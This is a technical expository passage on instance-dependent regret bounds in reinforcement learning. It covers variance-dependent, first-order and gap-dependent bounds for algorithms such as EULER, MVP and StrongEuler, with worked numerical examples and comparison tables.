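One gap remains in this argument. The law holds for the values $V^\pi$ of the policy the learner plays, but the learner computes its bonuses from its own estimates $\hat V$. Azar and colleagues close the gap by noting that if $\hat V$ exceeds $V^\pi$ by $x$, the squares differ by at most $2Hx$. Added up over the run, these excesses are at most about $H$ times the bound $U$ on the regret. This puts $U$ on both sides of the inequality:

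$$U \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{HSA\,(KH^2+H^2U)}.$$

If $x\le\sqrt{a+bx}$, then $x\le\sqrt a+b$. So $U$ is at most about $\sqrt{H^3SAK}+H^3SA$, and the error in the variances adds only a term that does not grow with $K$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks several such sums of variances, computed from optimal, optimistic and pessimistic values, and suggests that all of them are of order at most $KH^2$ for large $K$.

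The variances of the actual problem disappear from the bound only when the proof replaces their sum by $KH^2$. Stopping one step earlier gives a bound of about

$$\sqrt{HSA\sum_{k,h}\sigma_{k,h}^2}$$

plus burn-in terms. The variance-dependent bounds in the literature differ mainly in how they limit this sum.

### EULER

Zanette and Brunskill gave the first such bound for episodic problems, for an algorithm named EULER (episodic upper lower exploration in reinforcement learning). It uses the largest variance at any single step:

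$$\mathbb Q^* = \max_{s,a,h}\Big(\mathrm{Var}\,R(s,a)+\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}V^*_{h+1}(s')\Big),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward, which may itself be random. For problems whose rules are the same at every step, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\mathbb Q^*HSAK}+S^{3/2}AH^2\big(\sqrt S+\sqrt H\big),$$

ignoring logarithms. They proved that the same algorithm also satisfies a bound with leading term $\mathcal G\sqrt{SAK}$, where $\mathcal G$ is the largest total reward possible in an episode. Since $\mathcal G$ is at most $H$, the rate is never worse than $H\sqrt{SAK}$, which is the best achievable in the worst case for these problems.

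In the running example with unchanging rules, the worst-case leading term is about $22\sqrt K$. If the per-step variance is 0.01, EULER's leading term is $\sqrt K$. After 10,000 episodes, that is 100 instead of 2,200. But EULER's burn-in term is about 8,500, so its leading term is larger than its burn-in term only after about 70 million episodes.

EULER does not need to know $\mathbb Q^*$ or $\mathcal G$. Some earlier algorithms for problems that never restart needed an upper limit on the range of $V^*$ as an input. Setting it too high increased the regret, and setting it too low could make the algorithm fail. EULER instead computes the variance of its own estimates, which approaches the true variance as data accumulate. To stay optimistic in the meantime, it keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each state's value and adds a correction based on the difference between them.

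This correction weights each next state by how often it occurs. Suppose a next state has probability one in a thousand and its value is known only to lie between 0 and 5. If the values of the other next states are known accurately, the correction is only about $0.16/\sqrt n$, ignoring constants. The correction can be large only where the learner often reaches states whose values are uncertain, and those visits soon reduce the uncertainty. It therefore shrinks faster than the main part of the bonus, so the true variance determines the leading term.

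Several familiar kinds of problems have a small $\mathbb Q^*$ or $\mathcal G$. The table gives the leading terms, without constants and logarithms, for the running example with unchanging rules.

| Problem | Leading term | With 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any problem | $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ | $22\sqrt K$ |
| Contextual bandit | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ | $10\sqrt K$ |
| Total reward at most 1 | $\sqrt{SAK}$ | $4.5\sqrt K$ |
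| Per-step variance 0.01 | $\sqrt{0.01\,HSAK}$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| Deterministic | 0 | 0 |

In a contextual bandit, actions affect the immediate reward but not the next state. For example, a website chooses an article for each visitor, but the choice doesn't affect who visits next. The expected reward after the current step is then the same for all states, so their values differ by at most 1, the largest difference in immediate reward. The leading term of EULER's bound matches the best rate for contextual bandits, even though the algorithm plans ahead over all $H$ steps.

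The row for a total reward of at most 1 covers problems with a single reward for reaching a goal, and its leading term does not depend on the length of the episode. This partly answers Jiang and Agarwal's 2018 question of whether longer episodes make learning harder even when the total reward stays bounded. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) proved that the variances of $V^*$ along the learner's path add up to at most about $8K$ plus a constant, with no factor of $H$.

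In a deterministic problem, $\mathbb Q^*$ is zero and the regret grows only logarithmically with $K$. A separate analysis of this case gives a bound of $SAH^2$, or 500 in the running example. A learner that knew in advance that the problem was deterministic would need to try each of the 20 state-action pairs only once, and its regret would be at most 100.

Zanette and Brunskill also analysed a chain in which the learner must keep moving right to reach the reward, a standard example of a problem that defeats random exploration. With 50 states, 50 steps and 2 actions, the worst-case leading term is $500\sqrt K$ and EULER's is about $10\sqrt K$. They suggest that truly hard problems may be rarer than expected. Maillard, Mann and Mannor had introduced the same variance measure in 2014 and computed it for six common test problems, including mountain car and taxi. The measure was often much smaller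 than the range of the values. It also correlated with how hard the problems were to learn, though six problems are too few to show that variance was the reason.

### First-order bounds

A first-order, or small-value, bound depends on how much reward the best policy earns. If the total reward $X$ lies between 0 and $H$, then $X^2\le HX$, so the variance of $X$ is at most $H$ times its mean. Substituting this into the sum of variances in the variance bound gives a leading term of $\sqrt{H^2SAKv^*}$, where $v^*$ is the best policy's average total reward. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* proves this rate for MVP and shows it is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

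With $v^*=0.05$ in the running example, the leading term falls from $50\sqrt K$ to $5\sqrt K$, mainly because the learner can now lose at most 0.05 per episode. This smaller maximum loss also makes the bound vacuous until about 10,000 episodes, compared with 100 for the worst-case rate.

The version for costs is more useful. If the best policy's average total cost is $c^*$, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{H^2SAKc^*}+SAH^2$. With $c^*=0.05$, the leading term is again $5\sqrt K$, but a bad policy can still lose almost 5 per episode. An example is a robot that can learn to avoid nearly all collisions.

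A variance bound can be much smaller than a first-order bound, because a policy can have a high value but no variance if, for example, it earns exactly 5 in every episode.

### Sharper measures of variance

EULER's $\mathbb Q^*$ overstates the randomness when only a few steps are random. In the example where the first transition decides whether the learner earns 4 or nothing, $\mathbb Q^*$ is 4. EULER's first bound uses this variance for all five steps and gives $20\sqrt K$, and its bound based on the largest total reward gives $18\sqrt K$. The variances add up to only 4 per episode, so a bound based on that sum would give about $9\sqrt K$.

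Zhou, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound of this kind for a variant of MVP. They assume unchanging rules and a total reward of at most 1, and their rate is

$$\sqrt{SA\min\{\mathrm{Var}^\Sigma_K,\;K\,\mathrm{Var}^*\}}+\Gamma SA.$$

$\mathrm{Var}^\Sigma_K$ is the sum of the per-step variances along the paths the learner took, computed with $V^*$. $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is the largest variance of the total reward under any policy, and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of next states any action can lead to.

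Either measure can be smaller. If the next state is always uniformly random and every state is equally valuable, $\mathrm{Var}^\Sigma_K$ is zero, but a policy that makes mistakes in only some states has a random total reward. If the learner rarely enters the only random part of a problem, $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is tiny, but the variance along a path that does enter it can be large.

In a deterministic problem this bound is $SA$ up to logarithms. For the 50-step combination lock, ignoring constants and logarithms, it gives an average loss below one half after about 200 episodes, compared with 2.6 billion under the simple UCBVI bound. The learner does not need to know that the lock is deterministic.

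For problems whose rules may change with the step, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* shows that MVP has regret of order $\sqrt{HSAK\,\mathrm{var}}+SAH^2$. Here var is the smaller of two quantities, each maximized over policies: the variance of the total reward, and the expected sum of the per-step variances of $V^*$.

Three papers from 2026 extend the idea to other settings:

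- In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action, so the number of states can be infinite. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) proves a rate of $d\sqrt{H\,\mathrm{Var}}+d^5H^4$, where Var is the sum of variances along the learner's path, computed with either $V^*$ or the values of the policies it played, whichever gives less.
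- Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities but not the losses. If the losses are random, the rate is $\sqrt{SA\mathbb VK}$, where $\mathbb V$ is their variance weighted by how often the learner visits each state and action. If an adversary chooses the losses, the rate depends instead on how large they are or how much they change.
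- For problems that never restart, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, prove a leading term of $\sqrt{SA\,\mathrm{Var}}$, where Var again measures the randomness of the transitions along the learner's path.

### What variance cannot explain

In a deterministic problem, the leading term of every variance bound on the learner's transitions is zero, leaving only the burn-in term. For MVP, this term is $SAH^2$, so the bound is the same for every deterministic problem of a given size. Worst-case bounds have the same weakness.

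These problems can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose we change the 50-step combination lock so that every action moves the learner forward and the last step always gives the reward. The numbers of states, actions and steps stay the same and the variance is still zero, but random play now earns the reward in every episode instead of almost never. The Atari tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues studied are also deterministic, and they vary widely in difficulty for PPO and DQN.

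*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* includes a deterministic problem in which any learner has to visit about half of all combinations of state, action and step to find a near-optimal policy. The $SAH^2$ term is therefore necessary for the hardest deterministic problem, and a better proof could not remove it. A bound that separates easy deterministic problems from hard ones has to use some property other than variance.

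Variance bounds grow like $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes whenever the variance per episode is positive, so on long runs they are looser than the logarithmic bounds based on the gaps between actions. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by dividing a measure of variance by the gaps.

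## Bounds that depend on the gaps between actions

Regret is the sum of gaps times visits, so a bound on how often the learner takes each wrong action also bounds its regret. In the two-armed bandit, the learner takes the wrong action about $\log K/\Delta^2$ times.

In an MDP, it is harder to bound how often the learner takes a wrong action, because uncertainty about later states can make that action look good. Suppose the learner has taken an action ten thousand times and knows almost exactly where it leads. If one of the next states has an action the learner has hardly tried, that action's optimistic estimate also raises the estimate of the first action, and the learner keeps choosing the first action. Earlier gap-dependent proofs avoided this problem by assuming that the learner reaches every state often enough whatever it does. Simchowitz and Jamieson removed the assumption with a technique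 they call clipping.

### When a mistake is possible

The argument tracks how much the learner overestimates at each single step. The surplus of an action is its estimate minus the value it would have if the learner knew the true transition probabilities but kept its estimates $\hat V$ for the next states:

$$E_h(s,a)=\hat Q_h(s,a)-r_h(s,a)-(P_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a).$$

For UCBVI, the surplus is at most about twice the bonus, because it includes both the bonus and the estimation error that the bonus covers. Unrolling the definition from step $h$ to the end of the episode shows that $\hat V_h(s)-V^\pi_h(s)$ is the expected sum of the surpluses when the learner starts from $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$.

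Now suppose the learner takes an action with gap $g$ in state $s$ at step $h$. It chose the action with the highest estimate, and its estimates are never too low, so $\hat V_h(s)$ is at least $V^*_h(s)$. After this action its policy can earn at most $V^*_h(s)-g$ on average. The difference between the two is therefore at least $g$:

$$g\;\le\;\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\sum_{i=h}^{H}E_i(s_i,a_i)\;\Big|\;s_h=s\Big].$$

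A mistake with gap $g$ can occur only while the surpluses from that step onward add up to at least $g$ on average. In the running example, a mistake with gap 0.5 at step 1 requires an average surplus of at least 0.1 on at least one of the five steps. The inequality holds whichever step this is, so it needs no assumption about how often the learner visits the later states.

### Clipping

Surpluses shrink with experience but never reach zero, so adding all of them up gives a bound that grows like $\sqrt K$. Clipping replaces every surplus below a threshold $\varepsilon$ with zero:

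$$\mathrm{clip}(x\mid\varepsilon)=x\ \text{ if } x\ge\varepsilon,\qquad 0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

To see why this is allowed, take an episode in which the learner's first wrong action comes at step $\tau$. It has lost nothing before that step. Let $L$ be the average loss from there to the end. $L$ is at least the gap of that wrong action, so it is at least the smallest positive gap, $\Delta_{\min}$. It is also at most the average sum of the remaining surpluses. With the threshold at $\Delta_{\min}/2H$, clipping removes less than $\Delta_{\min}/2H$ at each of at most $H$ steps, so it removes at most $\Delta_{\min}/2$ in total, which is no more than $L/2$. The surpluses that remain still add up to at least half the loss. Averaging over all paths gives

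$$V^*_1-V^\pi_1\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H\mathrm{clip}\Big(E_h\;\Big|\;\frac{\Delta_{\min}}{2H}\Big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side also clips the surpluses of the best actions, so they stop adding to the bound once the learner has taken those actions often enough. In the worst-case proof, they keep adding up even if the learner takes only the best actions.

The clipping threshold can be higher for suboptimal actions. If an action with gap $g$ has a surplus below $g/4H$, most of the overestimate that led the algorithm to choose it must come from later steps, and the surplus is at most $1/H$ of their contribution. The proof therefore drops this surplus and multiplies the later ones by $1+1/H$. Over an episode these factors multiply to less than $e$, so the loss in one episode is at most $2e$ times the sum of the surpluses, each clipped at the larger of $\Delta_{\min}/2H$ and $g/4H$.

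The last step is to sum the surplus over the run. After $n$ visits the surplus is about $C/\sqrt n$, where $C^2$ is the variance of the next state's value times a logarithm. It exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$ only for the first $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ visits, and its sum over those visits is at most $2C^2/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=g/4H$ and a variance of at most $H^2$, an action with gap $g$ contributes about $H^3\log K/g$. A best action has a gap of zero, so $\Delta_{\min}$ takes the place of $g$ and the contribution is about $H^3\log K/\Delta_{\min}$.

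The threshold is much lower than the surplus at which a learner would normally stop making the mistake. In the running example, where the gap is 0.5, the threshold is 0.025. With the simple UCBVI bonus of $14.8/\sqrt n$, the surplus can stay above 0.025 for about 1.4 million visits. If the later states were already well explored, the learner would drop the action when its surplus fell below 0.5, after about 3,500 visits. The proof allows for 400 times as many visits because the overestimate could arise at any step on the path, so it spreads the gap over all the steps.

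### One bound for short and long runs

Without clipping, the surpluses of an action add up to about $2C\sqrt N$ after $N$ visits. Clipping adds a second limit, $2C^2/\varepsilon$, that does not depend on $N$, and the action contributes the smaller of the two. They are equal at $N=C^2/\varepsilon^2$, the visit at which the surplus falls to the threshold. Up to that point the contribution grows like $\sqrt N$, and afterwards it grows only through the logarithm inside $C$.

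Simchowitz and Jamieson's general theorem applies this choice to groups of actions. For problems whose rules are the same at every step, the bound holds for any cut-off on the gaps. Ignoring logarithms, the $m$ wrong actions with gaps below the cut-off together contribute $\sqrt{H^2mK}$, and every other wrong action contributes $H^3$ divided by its gap. The best actions contribute the smaller of the two corresponding expressions. When all the gaps are tiny, the square roots add up to the worst-case rate $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$. When the gaps are large and the run is long, the bound is logarithmic in $K$. The learner doesn't need to know the gaps or the cut-off, which are used only in the analysis.

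### StrongEuler and its three terms

They proved the bound for StrongEuler, which makes two small changes to EULER's bonus. First, the logarithm in the bonus depends on the number of visits to the action rather than on the length of the run. With $\log T$ in the bonus, the burn-in part of the bound would grow like $\log T$ times another, very slowly growing factor, so the regret bound would not be strictly logarithmic. Second, the bonus is larger, which keeps the surplus non-negative at every step, a property they call strong optimism.

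With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $K$ at once, the regret of StrongEuler is at most a constant times

$$\log\frac{MT}{\delta}\left(\sum_{\text{wrong }(s,a)}\frac{H^3}{\Delta(s,a)}+\frac{H^3\,|Z_{\mathrm{opt}}|}{\Delta_{\min}}+H^4SA\max(S,H)\log\frac{MH}{\Delta_{\min}}\right),\qquad M=(SAH)^2.$$

Here $\Delta(s,a)$ is the smallest gap of action $a$ in state $s$ over the steps, and the sum covers state-action pairs that are not best at any step. $Z_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the set of pairs that are best at some step. This set has $S$ members if each state has a unique best action that is the same at every step. The paper's example is a race car driving many laps, where the best action depends on the step only in the first and last laps.

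Setting $\delta=1/T$ gives a bound on expected regret. The theorem's bound then fails with probability at most $1/T$, and regret is at most $T$ when it does, so failures add at most 1 to expected regret. A more precise version of the theorem shows that this choice of $\delta$ is the main reason the bound grows with $K$. If $\delta$ is fixed, the logarithms in the wrong-action and smallest-gap terms stop growing once $T$ exceeds $H$ divided by the gap.

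With unchanging rules, the running example has 10 best pairs and 10 wrong ones. Suppose every gap is 0.5, the failure probability is 0.05 and the constant in front is 1. Then $M$ is 10,000 and the outer logarithm is $\log(10^6K)$. The last column gives the values at 8.6 million episodes, where that logarithm is 29.8.

| Term | Before logarithms | After 8.6 million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions, $10\cdot 125/0.5$ | 2,500 | 74,000 |
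| Best actions, $125\cdot10/0.5$ | 2,500 | 74,000 |
| Burn-in, $625\cdot20\cdot10$ | 125,000 | 42.9 million |
| Greatest possible regret, $5K$ | | 43 million |

The bound is vacuous until about 8.6 million episodes because burn-in makes up more than 99% of it. The two gap terms alone would become informative after about 24,000 episodes.

As the bound predicts, regret on a fixed problem eventually grows like $\log K$, and larger gaps make it smaller. But the bound is too large, and in this range it hardly depends on the gaps. It would become informative after 8.1 million episodes if every gap were 1 instead of 0.5, and after 13.2 million if every gap were 0.01. The gaps are supposed to measure difficulty, but a hundredfold change in them changes the number of episodes needed by less than a factor of two, because the burn-in term contains the gap only inside a logarithm.

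Part of the upper bound's size is unavoidable. For any chosen set of gaps below $H/8$, Simchowitz and Jamieson construct a problem with those gaps on which every reasonable algorithm (one that doesn't do well on one problem by failing on others) eventually has regret of at least order $\log K$ times the sum of $H^2/\Delta(s,a)$. With ten states, eight of which have a wrong action with a gap of 0.5, this lower bound is about $400\log K$, or 6,400 after 8.6 million episodes, ignoring constants. The upper bound is almost 7,000 times as large.

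Like EULER, StrongEuler does better on favourable problems without being told that they are favourable. If the total reward is at most about 1, $H^3$ falls to $H$ in both gap terms, which makes each of them 100 in the example. In a contextual bandit, the wrong-action term no longer depends on $H$ and falls to 20. Strong optimism helps here. If two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, overestimates at later steps raise both estimates equally and cannot make the worse action look better. The mistake must then come from the action's own surplus, so the proof can clip at $g/4$ instead of $g/4H$. The same reasoning applies when the choice of action changes the transition probabilities only slightly. The burn-in stays at 125,000 in all these cases.

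### The price of the smallest gap

The term for the best actions is odd, since best actions cause no regret. It also depends only on the smallest gap anywhere in the problem. Suppose one wrong action in the running example has a gap of 0.0001 and the other nine still have gaps of 0.5. After a million episodes, the general theorem gives the following, again ignoring constants, logarithms and burn-in:

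- The nine clearly wrong actions contribute 2,250.
- The nearly tied action contributes 5,000.
- The best actions contribute 15,800. They would contribute 2,500 if every gap were 0.5.

The total is about 23,000, slightly more than the worst-case rate of 22,400, because the one nearly tied action cancels the benefit of the nine large gaps. Yet a learner that took that action at every step of every episode would lose only 500.

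Part of this comes from the proof, which clips every best action's surplus at the same low threshold. But Simchowitz and Jamieson also show that optimistic algorithms do have regret of this order on some problems. Their example has two steps, two actions and $2m+1$ states. The episode starts in a fixed state, where one action leads to a random state in a first group of $m$ and the other to a random state in a second group of $m$. In each of these states, one action gives nothing and the other gives a noisy reward, with mean $1/2+\varepsilon$ in the first group and $1/2$ in the second, where $\varepsilon$ is small. So the gap at the start is $\varepsilon$, and every other gap is at least $1/2$.

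The sum of the inverse gaps is about $m+1/\varepsilon$. After an optimistic learner has taken the slightly worse starting action $n$ times, it has visited each state in the second group about $n/m$ times, so it adds a bonus of about $\sqrt{m\log(1/\delta)/n}$ to each state's value. It estimates the starting action's value by averaging over the group. The bonuses are all positive, so averaging doesn't shrink them. The average bonus falls below $\varepsilon$ only after about $m\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ tries. Each try loses $\varepsilon$, so the regret is about $m\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$.

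Some of the actual estimation errors are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel, and the error of the average is only about $1/\sqrt n$. A learner that compared the total rewards of the two starting actions, as in a two-armed bandit, would need about $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ tries. With 100 states in each group, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, the optimistic learner loses about 300,000 in reward on this choice and the bandit learner about 3,000, ignoring constants. The paper describes this as over-exploration caused by optimism.

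The lower bound covers algorithms that add a bonus of at least the usual size to each state's estimated reward and then plan with the raised values, including UCBVI, EULER and StrongEuler. According to the paper, it also extends to optimistic Q-learning, but it doesn't apply to every learner. It also requires $\varepsilon$ to be small compared with $1/m$, up to logarithms, so it doesn't mean that optimism is this wasteful on a typical problem.

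### Replacing $H^3$ with $H^2$

Simchowitz and Jamieson left open whether the right factor in the wrong-action term is $H^3$ or the $H^2$ of their lower bound. Chen and colleagues found that $H^2$ is enough, up to logarithms, by analysing MVP, the algorithm with the smallest burn-in among the worst-case results. For problems whose rules may change with the step, their bound is

$$\left(\sum_{\text{wrong }(h,s,a)}\frac{\min(H^2\log K,\mathrm{Var}^c)}{\Delta_h(s,a)}+\frac{\min(H^2,\mathrm{Var}^c)\,|Z_{\mathrm{opt}}|}{\Delta_{\min}}+SAH^4\max(S,H)\right)\log K,$$

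where $Z_{\mathrm{opt}}$ now counts combinations of step, state and action. $\mathrm{Var}^c$ is a conditional total variance. One takes the episodes that pass through a particular state at a particular step, averages the sum of the per-step variances over them, and then takes the largest such average over all states, steps and policies.

The clipping argument loses a factor of $H$ because it spreads the gap evenly over $H$ steps and assumes the largest possible variance at each one. By the law of total variance, these variances cannot all be large in a typical episode. A tighter proof uses this fact by weighting the mistakes. For a wrong action, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the next state's value, $\Delta$ the action's gap, and $n$ the number of times the learner took it. We ignore logarithms and smaller terms.

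1. Each time the learner takes a wrong action, the gap is at most the average sum of the surpluses from there on. Multiply this inequality by $\sigma^2$ and add up over the whole run. The left side becomes $\sum\sigma^2\Delta n$.
2. On the right, each surplus now appears once for every earlier mistake in the same episode, with that mistake's $\sigma^2$ as its weight. The weights add up to at most the variance accumulated along the episode. Call the limit on this $W$.
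3. The surplus after $n$ visits is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the surpluses themselves add up to about $R=\sum\sigma\sqrt n$. This gives $\sum\sigma^2\Delta n\le WR$.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $R^2\le\big(\sum\sigma^2\Delta n\big)\big(\sum1/\Delta\big)\le WR\sum1/\Delta$. Dividing by $R$ gives $R\le W\sum1/\Delta$.

The regret is at most about $R$, so $W$ replaces $H$ times the largest variance. The best actions still need a form of clipping because they have no gap to put on the left side.

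How much this helps depends on the episode length, because the first term contains $H^2\log K$, which is smaller than $H^3$ only if $\log K$ is smaller than $H$. With a million episodes, $\log K$ is about 14, so in five-step problems like the running example any gain has to come from a small conditional variance. The burn-in is still $SAH^4\max(S,H)$, or 125,000 in the running example, which is the term that kept the StrongEuler bound vacuous for so many episodes.

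Chen and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for the wrong-action term, up to logarithms. Their construction shows why the variance has to be conditional. The learner waits in a state and moves to a decision state with probability $1/(LH)$ at each step. There it picks an action that gives a reward of $\sqrt L$ with probability close to one half, and otherwise nothing. They allow the reward at a single step to exceed 1, provided the total for the episode stays within $H$. The variance at the decision state is about $L$, but only about one episode in $L$ reaches it, so the variance of a typical episode stays below a constant. The regret is still at least of order $L\log K/\Delta$ for each wrong action.

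The reason is that logarithmic regret depends on how many times the learner must try a wrong action before ruling it out. A rarely visited state requires as many tries as a frequently visited one, but they take more episodes. With $L=25$, $H=5$ and a gap of 0.5, the learner needs about 1,400 tries to rule out a wrong action over a million-episode run. At any particular step it reaches the decision state once in 125 episodes, so those tries take at least 170,000 episodes. Over shorter runs the rare state adds little regret, at most 0.004 per episode. The unconditional variance is therefore enough for bounds of order $\sqrt K$, while the gap-dependent bound includes losses that many runs are too short to incur.

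### Learners without a transition model

StrongEuler and MVP estimate the probability of every transition. Q-learning stores only one value estimate per step, state and action, and moves it part of the way towards each new outcome. This takes far less memory, but the surplus of a Q-learning estimate mixes old and new value estimates, so the summation for StrongEuler does not carry over directly. Yang, Yang and Du's *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret* proves a logarithmic regret bound for Q-learning. Its rate, $H^6SA\log(SAT)/\Delta_{\min}$, treats every action as if it had the smallest gap. In the running example with gaps of 0.5 and a leading constant of 1, the bound is vacuous until about 2.4 million episodes, which is earlier than for StrongEuler because the Q-learning bound has no burn-in term with $S^2$.

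Chen and colleagues list two later Q-learning algorithms that combine a logarithmic bound with the best worst-case rate. The gap terms in the algorithms' bounds also shrink as the per-step variance falls, but the burn-in term contains $H^7$ for one algorithm and $H^9$ for the other.

In a linear MDP, the number of features $d$ takes over the role of $S$ and $A$ in the bounds. A learner can estimate values by regression on the features and add a bonus that is large for combinations of features it has rarely seen. Earlier gap-dependent bounds for linear MDPs were of order $d^3H^5/\Delta_{\min}$, for algorithms that don't reach the best worst-case rate. In *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret*, Zhang and colleagues study LSVI-UCB++, which does reach it up to logarithms. They prove expected regret of order

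$$\frac{d^2H^3}{\Delta_{\min}}+d^6H^5.$$

The proof starts counting at the first wrong action of an episode, much like the clipping argument. In the numerical experiments, the algorithm's regret grew roughly logarithmically and stayed below that of the other algorithms tested.

According to the paper, the new bound improves on all the earlier ones only when $1/\Delta_{\min}$ exceeds about $d^4$, which with ten features means gaps below about 0.0001. With ten features, five steps and a gap of 0.5, its leading term is 25,000 but its burn-in term is about 3 billion, while the older rate gives about 6 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new guarantee is therefore about 500 times worse on this problem with clear gaps, despite its better leading term.

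They also prove two lower bounds. Every algorithm has regret of at least order $dH^3\log K/\Delta_{\min}$ on some linear MDP. For a broad class of algorithms whose bonuses stay active throughout learning, including LSVI-UCB++, the lower bound is $d^2H^3/\Delta_{\min}$, which matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Like the extra factor of $S$ in the two-step example above, the extra factor of $d$ is known to be necessary only for a certain kind of optimism. Whether some other algorithm can avoid it in linear MDPs remains open.

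### How likely a bad run is

All the high-probability bounds so far fix a failure probability $\delta$ in advance and limit the regret with probability at least $1-\delta$, but they don't limit it in the remaining runs. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) bounds the probability that regret exceeds $x$, for a range of values of $x$. These probabilities matter because algorithms tuned for the lowest expected regret can have very heavy tails, as earlier work on bandits found. A few unlucky rewards may make such an algorithm underestimate the best arm, and its small exploration bonuses then lead it to try that arm again only after a very long time.

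They study a version of UCBVI whose bonus at step $h$ is

$$(H-h)\sqrt{\frac{0.35\,S+\mu K^\alpha}{n}},$$

with $\mu>0$ and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 chosen by the user. In a standard bonus a logarithm takes the place of $\mu K^\alpha$. The regret then stays around or below a baseline of

$$m=\frac{128\,H^3SA\,(0.35\,S+\mu K^\alpha)}{\Delta_{\min}}.$$

In the running example, the chance that regret exceeds $m+5$ by more than $y$ is at most

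$$e^{-y^2/440K}+SAHK\,e^{-2\mu K^\alpha}.$$

For moderate $y$ the first part dominates, and the probability falls like the tail of a bell curve. For larger $y$ the second part dominates. It covers runs in which the learner's model of the problem is badly wrong and the regret could reach its maximum. A variant whose bonuses depend on the current episode instead of $K$ has a similar two-part bound, and its learner doesn't need to know the length of the run in advance.

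A larger $\alpha$ raises the baseline but lowers the chance of very high regret. In the running example with gaps of 0.5, regret over ten million episodes can be at most 50 million. With $\alpha=0$ and $\mu$ set so that the second part is 5%, the baseline is about 10 million. With $\alpha=1/4$ and $\mu=1$, the baseline rises to 38 million and the second part falls below $10^{-39}$. The bell-curve part has a spread of order $\sqrt K$, which is probably an artefact of the proof. Regret doesn't change in an episode where the learner plays a best policy, but the proof allows every step of every episode to add noise.

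Unlike most of the bounds above, this one states all its constants. With $\alpha=0$ and a total failure probability of 5%, it stops being vacuous in the running example after about 1.9 million episodes, sooner than the StrongEuler bound does with its constant set to 1. It has no separate burn-in term because the proof bounds the estimation error for every possible value function at once. This crude remedy adds a factor of $\sqrt S$ to the worst-case rate, and here it multiplies the gap term by about $S$. With only ten states, that loosens the bound less than the careful treatment does.

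The same paper gives explicit constants for optimistic Q-learning, and there the result is very different. The baseline is

$$\frac{3242\,e\,SAH^6\,\big(\log(2SAHK)+\mu K^\alpha\big)}{\Delta_{\min}},$$

so the constant in front is about 8,800. In the running example the bound is vacuous until about 36 billion episodes, compared with the 2.4 million that the same rate gives with a constant of 1.

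## Why states the best policy never visits should not count

In one four-step problem, the agent starts with a choice of two actions. One begins the best path, which earns 0.9 in total. The other loses 0.5 and leads into a region where every state offers ten actions. The region branches from one state at step 2 to ten at step 3 and a hundred at step 4. In each of these states, one action is best and the other nine lose 0.001.

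The region contains 999 wrong actions, each with a gap of 0.001, so together they add almost a million to a sum of inverse gaps. But the best policy never enters the region. Once a learner knows that the first action is bad, it has no reason to find out which of ten nearly equal actions is best in a state it will never visit again.

*Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that runs a red light at a crowded intersection. Steering can make the crash slightly less severe, but the learner needs to learn to stop at the light. The paper replaces the value-function gap with a quantity that also counts what the learner has lost on the way to a state.

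### The return gap

Let $B$ be the step at which the learner takes its first wrong action in an episode. The return gap of action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ is

$$\overline\Delta_h(s,a)=\max\Big\{\Delta_h(s,a),\;\min_\pi\frac1H\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{h}\Delta_i(s_i,a_i)\;\Big|\;s_h=s,\ a_h=a,\ B\le h\Big]\Big\}.$$

The minimum is over all policies that can make a mistake on the way to the state-action pair or at the pair itself. The sum adds the gaps of the actions up to and including step $h$, and dividing by $H$ spreads that loss over the episode.

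Every policy that enters the region has already lost 0.5, so each pair there has a return gap of about $0.5/4=0.125$, even for the best actions, whose ordinary gap is zero. No policy can reach the pairs on the best path after a mistake, so the condition $B\le h$ never holds there. Dann and colleagues therefore set the return gap of those pairs to zero and leave them out of the bound.

Apart from burn-in, the regret of StrongEuler is then at most of order

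$$\sum_{\overline\Delta_h(s,a)>0}\frac{\sigma^2_h(s,a)}{\overline\Delta_h(s,a)}\,\log K,$$

where $\sigma^2_h(s,a)$ is the variance of the reward plus that of the next state's value. The algorithm is the one Simchowitz and Jamieson analysed, and only the proof is new. Their bound has an extra factor of $H$ on the wrong actions, and it divides $H$ by the smallest gap for every best action. The table compares the two bounds on the example, with all variances set to 1 and without constants, logarithms or burn-in.

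| Pairs | Number | Each adds, with ordinary gaps | Each adds, with return gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions in the region | 999 | 4,000 | 8 |
| Best actions in the region | 111 | 4,000 | 8 |
| Bad first action | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Actions on the best path | 4 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,115 | 4.46 million | 8,882 |

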